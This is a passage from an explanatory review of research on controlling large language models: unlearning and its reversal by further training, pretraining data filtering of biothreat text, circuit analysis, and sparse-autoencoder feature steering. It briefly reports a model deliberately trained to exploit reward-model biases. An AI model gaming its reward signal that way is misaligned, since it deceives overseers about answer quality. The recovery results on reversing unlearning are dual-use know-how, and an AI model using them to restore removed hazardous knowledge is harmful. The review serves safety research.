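*Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember* (2026) found that LLaVA models, which handle images as well as text, forgot less at the larger size. After NPO, the 7-billion-parameter model still answered 22% of forget-set questions correctly, and the 13-billion-parameter model answered 36%. The larger model also suffered less damage, scoring 73.7 on a general benchmark after gradient ascent, compared with 74.0 before. Both differences would follow if the same training changed the larger model less. As with steering, researchers would need to compare forgetting at equal levels of damage before attributing the difference to size.

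### Why some items resist

The choice of forget set can matter as much as the choice of method. *A Neuro-inspired Interpretation of Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) found that NPO usually did less damage than gradient ascent with a retain set, but did more for some items. Feng, Li and colleagues estimate an item's difficulty by making small random changes to the weights and measuring how much the item's probability shifts. Items whose probability barely shifts, including frequently seen text, should be harder to unlearn.

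Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, look for the cause in the model's circuits. They first find groups of items that are especially easy or hard to unlearn and map the connections each group uses. For any other item, they measure how similar its circuit is to the easy one (s_E) and to the hard one (s_H), and calculate

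difficulty = (1 − s_E) / [(1 − s_E) + (1 − s_H)].

An item with similarities of 0.8 to the easy circuit and 0.6 to the hard one scores 0.2/(0.2 + 0.4) ≈ 0.33, so it should be fairly easy to unlearn. Researchers can calculate this score before unlearning anything.

On TOFU, with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the score predicted difficulty well. Unlearning effectiveness averaged 57.8% on the standard forget set, 61.1% on items scored as easy and 43.7% on items scored as hard. Unlearning the hard items also did slightly more damage to retained knowledge.

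Easy items relied more on a small number of heavily used connections between early and middle MLPs, so changing a few of them could remove the answer. Hard items used a wider variety of connections, more of them close to the output. For example, a direct connection from the tenth MLP to the output appeared in 36% of hard circuits and 20% of easy ones. These are differences of degree, and Cheng and colleagues did not test whether cutting the late connections makes a hard item easy to unlearn.

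The two difficulty measures were also negatively correlated across the TOFU items (−0.27), although a high value on each is supposed to mean that an item is hard to unlearn. So at least one of them must be missing much of what makes items hard. Under the circuit explanation, unlearning would get harder with size if larger models spread their knowledge over more connections, but a test on a 1-billion-parameter model can't show whether they do.

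### Above 30 billion parameters

Results on large models are scarce, mainly because of cost. *UCD* (2025) reports one for Llama 2 70B. NPO ran out of memory at that size on the available hardware, so the researchers used a method that doesn't train the large model. It adjusts the large model's output using the difference between the predictions of two smaller models, one trained with the forget set and one without.

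With 13-billion-parameter helpers, the 70-billion-parameter model nearly matched the forgetting of a model retrained without the forget set, and it scored about 62% on retained ability, compared with about 45% for the retrained model. This shows that a company could cheaply suppress chosen answers from a large model if it controls how users reach the model. The large model's weights never change, so anyone with a copy of them could run the model without the helpers, and the result is not evidence that the information was removed.

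### Filtering the data before training

If removing knowledge is so difficult, a developer can try to keep the model from learning it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch after filtering out text related to biological threats. Their stronger filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of keywords, about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. A milder version also used a small classifier to keep flagged but harmless documents in the final stage of training.

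They measured the remaining knowledge with the biology questions from WMDP. Always picking the longest option gets 46% of these right, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The filtered models knew far less about the subject than an unfiltered one and showed no visible loss of unrelated abilities.

The comparison method was circuit breaking, which resembles RMU. It trains a finished model so that its activations on harmful text point in a direction unrelated to the original one. At first it worked about as well as filtering, and slightly better on multiple-choice questions. But its effect quickly faded when the researchers trained the model on ordinary Wikipedia text, while the effect of filtering did not. The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of further training on the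 filtered subject, more than ten times as much as existing safeguards added after training could withstand.

O'Brien and colleagues tested only one model size. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They tested filtering out individual tokens and filtering out whole documents. Filtering worked better on larger models. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained without medical tokens predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When whole documents were removed instead, the equivalent unfiltered model used about one-thirtieth of the computing power.

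They also measured how much further training would restore the medical knowledge. Larger models needed less as a fraction of their original training, and this fraction fell faster with size for RMU than for filtering. At 1.8 billion parameters, the RMU model recovered with one-thirteenth as many tokens as the model trained without medical tokens. Before this further training, the RMU model was much worse than the filtered model at predicting medical text, so a test at that point would have favoured RMU even though its effect was easier to reverse.

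This is the clearest case in unlearning where a small-model result would overstate control of a larger model, though it covers only one method and models well below 7 billion parameters. The trend is a good reason to repeat the recovery test for RMU at each model size.

Filtering also has limits. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could still use hazardous information from the prompt, though circuit breaking helped prevent this. O'Brien and colleagues also suspect that filtering is better at removing precise knowledge than general tendencies such as toxicity, which a model can show without knowing any particular fact. Filtering has to happen before training, so a developer who discovers a dangerous ability in a finished model must either suppress it or train the model again.

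## Circuits found in small models and looked for in large ones

In principle, altering a circuit is the most precise way to change a trained model. The tools for finding circuits work on a 70-billion-parameter model, and at least one well-studied circuit follows much the same steps in models of several sizes. But there is much less evidence that large models can be controlled through their circuits. The clearest example of repairing a faulty circuit is in a model with about 350 million parameters, and the repair works only if the researcher already knows which answers are wrong.

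### Activation patching

Most circuit research uses activation patching, in which the researcher copies an activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another. For example, a model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". If the second half reads "Mary gave a drink to" instead, the correct answer is "John". The researcher can copy the output of one attention head from the run on the first prompt into the run on the second. If "Mary" then becomes more likely, that head carries information that helps decide the name.

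An attention head can affect the answer directly, through what it adds to the residual stream, or indirectly, when a later head uses what it added. Path patching separates these effects. The researcher patches one head but holds the other heads at their original activations, so the change can't reach the output through them. After finding the heads with the largest direct effect, the researcher looks for earlier heads that affect those, working backwards from the output.

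### The indirect-object circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used path patching to explain how GPT-2 small completes sentences like the one about Mary and John. The model prefers the right name to the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences. On average, it scores the right name 3.56 higher than the wrong one, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely (e^3.56 ≈ 35). For the patches, they used sentences with three unrelated names, which keep the grammar but remove the information needed to choose.

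They identified 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven groups. Roughly in the order in which the model runs them:

1. Previous-token heads copy information about the first "John" to the token after it.
2. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John", and induction heads attend to the token after it. Both groups pass on the position of the earlier "John".
3. Four S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) bring this information to the end of the sentence and turn the attention of later heads away from "John".
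4. Three name-mover heads attend mostly to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.
5. Two negative name-mover heads lower the score of the names they attend to, perhaps to limit the cost of confident mistakes.
6. Eight backup name-mover heads take over the copying if a researcher disables the regular name movers.

The algorithm is therefore to list the names, discard the repeated one and output the other. If the model works this way, repeating "Mary" should cause errors. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, the error rate rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. Repeating "John" instead lowered it to 0.4%. They admit that someone could have found this weakness without knowing the circuit.

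Even this unusually detailed account covers only part of the computation, because the circuit contains only attention heads. Wang and colleagues left the MLPs running as usual, and the model can't do the task with all the MLPs after the first layer disabled.

### What faithfulness does and doesn't establish

A circuit is faithful if it can do the task about as well as the whole model when everything outside it is disabled. Wang and colleagues tested this by replacing the output of every head outside the circuit with that head's average output over the three-name sentences. The score gap between the right and wrong names fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance.

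But a faithful circuit can leave out components that the model also uses. A smaller version, without the backup and negative heads, came within 0.1 of the whole model's score gap, at least as close as the full 26-head circuit. To test for missing parts, Wang and colleagues disabled the same heads in the circuit and the whole model. If the circuit were complete, both would get worse by the same amount. They did for random sets of heads and for whole groups, but a targeted search found sets for which the two score gaps differed by up to 3.09, almost as much as the model's original score gap.

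A circuit's completeness matters more for control than its faithfulness. If researchers disable a faithful but incomplete circuit, the model may still do the task using components they never found.

### The same algorithm in different heads

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at many points during training on 300 billion tokens. They also measured task performance, but not circuits, in models with up to 12 billion parameters. Besides the indirect-object task, they studied gendered pronouns, subject–verb agreement and completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year.

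Patching every connection separately would have taken too long, so the researchers used gradients to estimate the importance of all connections at once. They then looked for the smallest set that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

Tigges and colleagues found that models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters used broadly the same algorithm for the indirect-object task. The 70-million-parameter model never learned the task. In the others, information about the repeated name reached S-inhibition heads, which directed the name-mover heads. Each step generally explained more than 50% of the relevant effect, and the figure was above 70% for the heads that act directly on the output. Once the circuit had formed, these percentages stayed stable for the rest of training.

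The particular heads did change during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Other heads took over when heads stopped performing a role, and performance did not fall. Larger models also tended to have circuits with more components, and the correlation between model size and circuit size ranged from 0.6 to 0.9, depending on the task.

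Even the same kind of head can have opposite effects in two models. GPT-2 small's negative name movers lower the score of the correct name, while similar heads in Pythia lower the score of the wrong name. Disabling them would increase the correct name's lead in GPT-2 small and reduce it in Pythia, so an intervention copied from one model to the other could have the opposite of its intended effect.

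Researchers can therefore use a circuit from a small model to decide what kinds of heads to look for in a larger one, but it is unreliable for choosing which heads to change. This is consistent with Trott's findings about where heads form. Tigges and colleagues also warn that harder tasks, which small models can't do, may allow more varied algorithms. The largest model they traced is itself small, so these results provide no direct evidence about models above 30 billion parameters.

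### Multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tried the same tools on the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, the study that Hendrycks and Hiscott cite. They examined how Chinchilla outputs the letter A, B, C or D once it has identified the correct answer.

Smaller models in the family couldn't reliably answer multiple-choice questions. On the MMLU exam, the 1- and 7-billion-parameter models chose the right letter 25% and 26% of the time, no better than guessing, while the 70-billion-parameter model scored 68%. Lieberum and colleagues think this is probably because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training data, rather than because the task is inherently hard. Either way, the smaller models have no working circuit to compare with the large model's.

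The researchers calculated how much each attention head and MLP directly raised the score of the right letter, using questions from six subjects in which Chinchilla did well. Of about 5,200 components, 45 (32 heads and 13 MLPs) accounted for 80% of the total positive effect. When the researchers copied the activations of all 45 from one question into a run on another, the model mostly chose the letter that was right for the first question.

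This is a very limited form of control over a large model. The researchers needed a run that already contained the answer they wanted, and they changed only one letter.

It was harder to work out what the heads were doing. Some attended to the correct letter and copied it. Others mostly attended to one fixed letter, whichever answer was correct, or spread their attention evenly over all four. Still others seemed to amplify information already present. The model's good performance therefore seems to come from a mixture of a general method and narrower heuristics.

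Lieberum and colleagues concentrated on the heads that attend to the correct letter. An attention head chooses where to attend by comparing a query vector at the current token with a key vector at each earlier token. They could reduce these vectors to three dimensions without harming the heads' performance, which suggested a simple feature such as "second item in a list". They tested this idea by changing the prompts:

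- **Formatting:** replacing line breaks with semicolons or removing the introductory sentence made no significant difference.
- **Random letters:** with labels such as O, E, B and P, the simplified heads recovered only a third to a half of the model's performance, as measured by its prediction error.
- **Numbers:** with the labels 1 to 4, the heads seemed to contribute nothing, but Chinchilla itself also did poorly.

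So the heads use something like position in a list, but also something specific to the letters A to D. Hendrycks and Hiscott are right that the explanation broke down when the format changed, but only some changes had this effect. With numbers, the explanation is hardly at fault, because the model broke down too.

Lieberum and colleagues call their results "relatively noisy and at times contradictory". For instance, the two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects when patched, and the researchers had no satisfying explanation for this. They studied mainly the last stage of the circuit and have only preliminary evidence about what feeds into it. The study shows that a model's size alone doesn't stop researchers from locating important components, but it includes no attempt to correct the model's mistakes.

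### Repairing a second task in GPT-2 Medium

Finding the components behind a task doesn't show how to improve a model's performance on it. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, showed how to do this in GPT-2 Medium, which has about 350 million parameters. They found an indirect-object circuit much like GPT-2 small's, then gave the model a different task, Colored Objects. Each prompt gives one solved example, then describes three things on a table, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one.

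GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three colours, but chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. It used many of the same heads as in the indirect-object task, including the mover heads that copy the answer. Three inhibition heads, which should reduce the mover heads' attention to wrong answers, were active but attended to all the colours, including the right one. The negative mover head, which lowers the score of whatever it attends to, mostly attended to the first token of the prompt and contributed little.

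Merullo and colleagues then forced these four heads to split their attention equally between the two wrong colours, but only at the last token of the prompt.

| Heads changed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover head | 78.1% |
| Three inhibition heads | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The changes introduced no new mistakes. When Merullo and colleagues changed the inhibition heads, the mover heads also attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the indirect-object circuit. This is strong evidence that the researchers understood how these heads work together, and that a circuit from one task can explain errors in another.

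The repair isn't practical, because someone has to identify the two wrong colours before changing the heads, and anyone who can do that already knows the answer. To be useful, it would need a way to direct the heads without that knowledge.

Disabling the task was easier. Other heads bring information about the question to the end of the prompt, and when the researchers stopped those heads from attending to the relevant words, accuracy fell to 35%, close to random guessing. Doing the same to random heads in the same layers left it at about 50%. This intervention doesn't require knowing the right colour. Disabling a circuit could therefore be more practical than repairing one for safety work, which may aim to stop a model from doing something, provided the researcher has found all the relevant parts.

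Merullo and colleagues suspect that GPT-2 Medium makes these errors because information about the question arrives too late for the inhibition heads to use it. A deeper model may have enough layers to avoid the problem. Repeating the experiment on a large model could then fail simply because the model already gets nearly every question right. A fair test would have to use a task on which the large model still makes mistakes and search again for the heads responsible.

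### Circuit tracing in Claude

Anthropic has since studied circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight production model that it released in October 2024 without disclosing its size. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Circuit Tracing*, and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied it to the model in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

Whole heads and MLPs can serve many unrelated purposes, so the method builds circuits from smaller units called features. The researchers train a separate network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLPs using a small number of active features. The transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. The version for Haiku had 30 million features.

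Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a replacement model that is easier to interpret. For an 18-layer test model, the best replacement model predicted the same next token as the original in only 50% of cases, on a test set that left out the easiest tokens. To study one prompt, the researchers add a correction for the remaining errors and reuse the original model's attention patterns. The outputs then match exactly, but the two models may still reach them in different ways.

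With the attention patterns fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is

A = a × w,

where a is the activity of the first feature and w is the combined weight of the direct paths between them. These effects form the connections in an attribution graph. By discarding the least important parts, the researchers typically keep about a tenth of the nodes and lose about 20% of the explained behaviour. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections often remain, so they group similar features by hand and test the resulting account on the original model.

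For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph suggested that Haiku first activates features for Texas and then uses them to reach "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Haiku therefore did use the intermediate step, although the graph also contained a more direct path from Dallas to Austin.

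The researchers estimate that the method gives them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. The published examples are successes, and even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. A success rate of one in four is useful for discovering how a model works but much less useful for controlling it, because someone who needs to fix a particular behaviour can't choose a different prompt when the method fails.

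Part of the difficulty was that the original method takes attention patterns as given, so it doesn't explain why a head attends where it does. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, developed a way to add this information to the graphs.

### Changing Claude's behaviour

Some of the experiments on Claude changed more than a single fact. When Claude Haiku writes a rhyming couplet, it sometimes activates features for the second line's final word before starting that line. Lindsey and colleagues activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at this point in 25 poems, and the model ended the line with the chosen word in 70% of cases. In one poem, they changed these features at each token in turn, and only the change at the line break had an effect. An ordinary steering vector could miss that position, so the graph helped with control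 here by showing where to intervene.

The closest counterpart to Merullo's repair involves a model with a deliberate fault. Researchers had trained it to exploit supposed biases in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. One of these was a bias toward poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. Lindsey and colleagues found features related to the biases. Suppressing these features reduced the probability of such a verse from about 48% to about 12%. In an answer about law schools, it reduced the share of completions that urged the user to call the emergency services from 42% to 6%, and the share that urged the user to vote from 56% to zero.

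This is closer to usable control than the experiment on GPT-2 Medium, because nobody had to supply the right answer for each prompt. But the researchers knew in advance which fault to look for, and these results come from only a few prompts. The model's tendency to recommend chocolate in recipes relied mostly on pathways other than the bias features. Suppressing those features still changed its suggested soup ingredient from chocolate to vegetables, but a stronger tendency might have survived.

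The experiments also give one reason why larger models could be easier to control. Haiku used the same features across languages more often than a smaller model did, so one change could work in several languages. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced antonym features with synonym features found using an English prompt, Haiku gave synonyms in French and Chinese as well. However, they had to set the synonym features to six times their normal activity, and the effect began only at about four times.

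Results from Haiku alone can't show whether circuit tracing works less often as models grow. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library for producing attribution graphs on popular open models. Researchers could use it to trace the same prompts in several sizes of one model family and compare how often the graphs lead to successful interventions.

### Training models with readable circuits

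OpenAI has taken a different approach with weight-sparse transformers, in which training forces most weights to zero. Each component then connects to only a few others, so a researcher has fewer paths to trace. Barez and colleagues group weight-sparse training with other methods that aim to make a model interpretable from the start rather than analyse it afterwards.

A readable circuit in a small weight-sparse model shows that a transformer can do the task with a simple mechanism. An ordinary large model may use a more complicated one, and sparse training doesn't simplify a model that already exists. To use this method for control, a company would have to train its large model to be sparse too and accept any loss of ability or increase in cost. Alternatively, researchers would have to show that a circuit in the sparse model corresponds to one in the ordinary model, then test whether changing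 the ordinary model's circuit has the expected effect.

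## Superposition and steering with learned features

Researchers can also steer a model with learned features like those used in circuit tracing. One possible obstacle is superposition, the overlap that arises when a model stores more features than it has dimensions. Some researchers expect superposition to make large models harder to control because they have more features to store, but large models also have wider residual streams, which should reduce the overlap. Tests of steering with learned features have mostly run into more ordinary problems, such as choosing the wrong feature.

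### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built tiny networks in which superposition is easy to see. Each network squeezes a list of features x into a shorter vector h, then tries to recover the list:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b),

where W is a matrix of learned weights, b is a learned offset and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W is the direction for one feature. With five features and two dimensions, at most two of the directions can be perpendicular.

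The network stores more features when each one is absent more often. If the features are nearly always present, it stores the two most important ones in a dimension each and leaves out the other three. If each feature is absent 80% of the time, it stores four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stores all five, spaced like the corners of a pentagon.

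Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72° apart, so their cosine is 0.31. Suppose all the directions have length 1 and only one feature is present, at strength 1. Its two neighbours then have readings of 0.31, and the two features further away have readings of −0.81. ReLU removes the negative readings, and a small negative offset can cancel the positive ones. But when several features are present together, their overlaps add up, and the network can no longer separate them reliably. Elhage and colleagues call these unwanted readings interference, which causes little error when features rarely occur together.

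The same overlap affects steering, because adding one feature's direction to an activation also changes the reading of every feature whose direction overlaps with it.

### How width affects overlap

At most d directions can all be perpendicular in d dimensions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with d. We can estimate how much these overlap from two random unit vectors. The squares of each vector's d components add up to 1, so they average 1/d, and the cosine between the vectors is typically about 1/√d.

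Now suppose k other features are active, each at strength 1. Their overlaps with the target feature are as likely to be negative as positive, so they partly cancel, and the total interference is about √(k/d).

| Model | Width (d) | Typical cosine | Interference from 100 active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 768 | 0.036 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4,096 | 0.016 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3 70B | 8,192 | 0.011 | 0.11 |

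The 70B model would need about 1,070 other active features to have as much interference as GPT-2 small has with 100. The difference in interference between the two Llama models is modest because the width only doubles from the 8B model to the 70B model, while the parameter count grows almost ninefold. If the 70B model also had twice as many features active at once, its interference would equal the 8B model's.

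On this estimate, superposition makes large models harder to control only if the number of active features grows faster than the width, or if features point in similar directions instead of random ones. The second possibility seems more serious. Features for the Golden Gate Bridge and San Francisco, for example, often occur together and probably have similar directions. Random overlaps partly cancel, but overlaps between related features can add up. In an invented example, ten active features that each have a cosine of 0.3 with the target would add 3 to its reading, compared with 0.11 from a hundred unrelated features in the 70B model. Extra width might not reduce this overlap, since it comes from similar meanings rather than too few dimensions.

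Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, checked the geometry in toy models and in four families of language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. For the language models, they used the output matrix, which has one vector per vocabulary token, and treated each token as a feature. The average squared cosine between these vectors fell roughly in proportion to 1/d, as the estimate predicts. In the toy models, the error also rose in proportion to the number of active features, which matches the k in the formula.

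Some features overlapped in the toy models too. Common features had nearly perpendicular directions, and a model of width d had room for roughly d²/2 of them, but rarer features overlapped more. By that formula, a model of width 768 has room for about 295,000 well-separated features, and one of width 8,192 has room for about 34 million. The rarest features in a large model may still be hard to isolate, and some of the behaviours that worry safety researchers are rare.

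This is good evidence that overlap between token vectors shrinks with width, but weaker evidence about steering, which usually targets more abstract features in the middle layers. Liu and colleagues also note that developers seem to have made models larger than 70 billion parameters mainly by adding depth, so the benefit of extra width may level off. Nobody can check the estimate directly in a real model, because an exact measurement requires knowing the model's true features (*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, 2025).

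### Training a sparse autoencoder and boosting a feature

A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to recover those features from the model's activations. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of them on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, which was then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. For an activation x, the autoencoder first calculates how active each feature is:

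fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·x + bᵢ),

where eᵢ is a learned vector that detects feature i and bᵢ is an offset. It then tries to rebuild the activation from the features' directions dᵢ:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ.

Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖.

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation. The second penalises feature activity, so the autoencoder learns to use only a few features at a time. A larger λ gives fewer active features but usually makes the rebuilt activation less accurate.

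The features come without names, so researchers usually have another language model read passages that activate a feature and write a short description. The description therefore covers what activates the feature, which may differ from how the feature affects the output.

A researcher can steer with a feature by adding a multiple of dᵢ to the activation, as with a contrastive steering vector, or by clamping the feature, which means fixing fᵢ at a chosen value. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) recount an example from Claude 3 Sonnet in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*. The model normally answered "Walk" when asked for the best way to get to a nearby grocery store, but it answered "Walk across the bridge" when a feature for transit infrastructure was clamped at five times its highest normal activity.

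### What goes wrong as dictionaries grow

The three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 were active on a given token. Templeton and colleagues found that larger dictionaries had lower training losses but a higher share of dead features, which never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens. That share was 2% in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, which left the largest with about 12 million working features.

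Features also split as dictionaries get larger. The smallest dictionary had one San Francisco feature, the middle one had two and the largest had eleven. This can be useful, since a narrower feature allows a narrower change. But a researcher who wants to steer towards San Francisco in general has to choose among the eleven, and any one of them may cover only part of the concept.

Other features are missing altogether. Anthropic believed that even its largest dictionary was orders of magnitude short of a complete set. The autoencoders also explained at least 65% of the variation in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. If a behaviour depends on a missing feature or on this unexplained remainder, boosting a learned feature may not affect it. Replacing the whole activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction also discards the remainder, which can cause side effects, whereas adding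 a feature's direction to the original activation leaves the remainder in place.

This explains more convincingly than overlap does how size could make control harder. If the number of features followed the d²/2 estimate, going from the 8B to the 70B Llama would require a dictionary with four times as many features. Each feature's vectors would also have twice as many dimensions, so the autoencoder would have eight times as many parameters. If the training budget were too small, more features would be missing from the dictionary, and steering would get worse even though the model itself had become less crowded.

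### Golden Gate Claude and its follow-up

The best-known demonstration of feature steering used the largest of these dictionaries. In May 2024, Anthropic amplified a feature that responds to text about the Golden Gate Bridge and images of it, and let the public talk to the resulting model for 24 hours. The model suggested spending $10 on driving across the bridge and paying the toll, and when asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that couldn't wait to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* describes the intervention as "a precise, surgical change" and says that similar changes to safety-related features could help make models safer.

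Five months later, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested 29 features related to social bias and politics in the same model. The researchers used strengths from −20 to 20 and measured general ability with two multiple-choice exams. For all 29 features, strengths between −5 and 5 did little damage to the exam scores, while stronger steering lowered them sharply and sometimes made the model unusable.

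Ronge and colleagues object that a feature could pass this test by having almost no effect on anything. That can't be true of all 29 features, because some changed the model's answers considerably within the safe range. Turning up a feature for anti-abortion views made the model choose anti-abortion answers 50% more often. Two features for neutrality and multiple perspectives reduced bias scores in all nine categories tested, with little or no loss of accuracy.

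The side effects were harder to predict. The anti-abortion feature also increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature about immigration changed them by only 3.9%. Raising a gender bias awareness feature from −5 to 5 increased measured gender bias by 10% and age bias by 13%. Anthropic concluded that feature steering "may not yet be a reliable way" to make targeted changes.

Superposition could cause such side effects, but it probably isn't the only cause. In a small comparison on the political questions, prompting had intended and unintended effects similar to those of feature steering. A prompt adds no feature vector to the activations, so the side effects may occur because the model has learned that people who hold one of these views often hold the other, an association that a perfect dictionary would not remove.

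### AxBench at 2 and 9 billion parameters

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared feature steering with other methods on the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models. For each of two layers in each model, the researchers took 500 concepts from the descriptions of existing sparse autoencoder features. The steered model answered ordinary instructions, and an AI judge gave each answer separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and writing fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three. For each concept, the researchers used five instructions to choose the best of 14 steering strengths, then tested that strength on five others.

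These are the average scores over the two layers, out of 2:

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference of averages | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.16 | 0.17 |

Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which trains a single vector on labelled examples to both detect and produce a concept. It came much closer to matching prompting than the other steering methods did, which suggests that steering along one direction can work fairly well if training finds the right one.

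Feature steering scored about the same in both models. It fell further behind prompting in the larger model only because that model followed written instructions better, which raised the prompting score by half. The wider gap therefore does not show that steering became weaker. The comparison is rough, because each layer had its own set of concepts and both models are small. Wu and colleagues could not extend it to the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, which has sparse autoencoders but had no public list of feature descriptions.

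The low scores are partly due to those descriptions, which often concern particular words and miss more general ideas. Wu and colleagues also tried choosing the feature that best detected each concept in labelled examples, but this gave slightly lower steering scores overall.

### Repeating the demonstration on Llama

Louapre (2025), in *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, tried to produce a similar effect in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with a feature for the Eiffel Tower. Anthropic had clamped features at five to ten times their highest normal activity. In Llama, strengths above about four times the highest normal activity almost always produced gibberish. The best strength was about twice that activity (a relative dose of about 0.5). The useful range around it was narrow, and the best strength varied between prompts.

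On 400 test prompts, scored much as in AxBench, the steered model averaged 1.03 for mentioning the tower, 1.35 for following the instruction and 0.78 for fluency. Its overall score was 0.44, against 1.67 for a model that Louapre simply told to mention the tower in every answer. Clamping the feature made the steered model mention the tower more often without making its writing worse, and discouraging repeated words made it more fluent.

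The larger multiples in Claude might mean that wider models tolerate stronger steering, as the interference estimate would suggest. But a feature's highest normal activity depends on the autoencoder as well as the model, so the same multiple can steer two models by different relative amounts. Anthropic also hasn't disclosed the size of Claude 3 Sonnet.

Ronge and colleagues tested many more features in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, and some worked well. One coffee feature responded to text about coffee in English, German and Japanese. Boosting it changed the model's favourite drink from a margarita to coffee. Other features were less predictable:

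- A feature described as "references to coffee" responded to the letters "coff", including in "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote about a casket instead.
- A tennis feature changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer at a strength of 1, and to tennis only at 2.
- A feature for coffee's effects on health produced coffee at a strength of 5, tea at 6 and faulty grammar at 8.
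- A feature for pigeons made the model name the American robin as an example of a bird.

One layer alone had five coffee features. For each one, Ronge and colleagues chose ten terms that matched its description, but the features did not consistently respond most strongly to their own terms. This made the descriptions a poor guide to which feature to use.

These are individual examples, so they can't show how often feature steering fails. The dictionaries were also small, with about 33,000 features per layer, roughly a thousandth the size of Anthropic's largest. A larger dictionary might have had separate features for coffee and coffins. The examples still help balance published successes, which researchers also tend to select by hand.

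### Choosing features by what they do

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that steering did badly in earlier tests because researchers chose features by what activates them. They distinguish input features, which detect something in the text, from output features, which make the model more likely to produce certain words. In Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, input features were common in the first half of the layers, output features were common in the last third, and few features were strongly both.

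To find output features, they apply the model's final prediction step to a feature's direction and list the 20 words with the highest scores. They then boost the feature strongly while the model processes a neutral phrase, "In my experience,". If one of the listed words becomes much more likely, the feature gets a high output score. The test takes one run of the model per feature and needs no examples of the concept.

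A feature for "primary" in layer 8 of one model had an output score close to zero. Steering with it did nothing at moderate strength and produced "school school school" at high strength. A feature for hair in layer 22 scored 0.81, and steering with it at the right strength produced a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

On AxBench, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the 9-billion-parameter model's average score from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 at the other, gains of 86% and 21%. Arad and colleagues describe a two- to threefold improvement because they compare their filtered results with the lower scores that Wu and colleagues had reported, not with their own unfiltered results. The filtered averages also cover only the concepts whose features met that threshold, while the scores for other methods cover all the concepts.

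Choosing features better makes feature steering competitive with several trained steering methods, but prompting still scored about twice as high. The output score may suit some targets better than others. For example, a hair feature should make the word "hair" more likely, but a deception feature may have no short list of words that reveals its effect.

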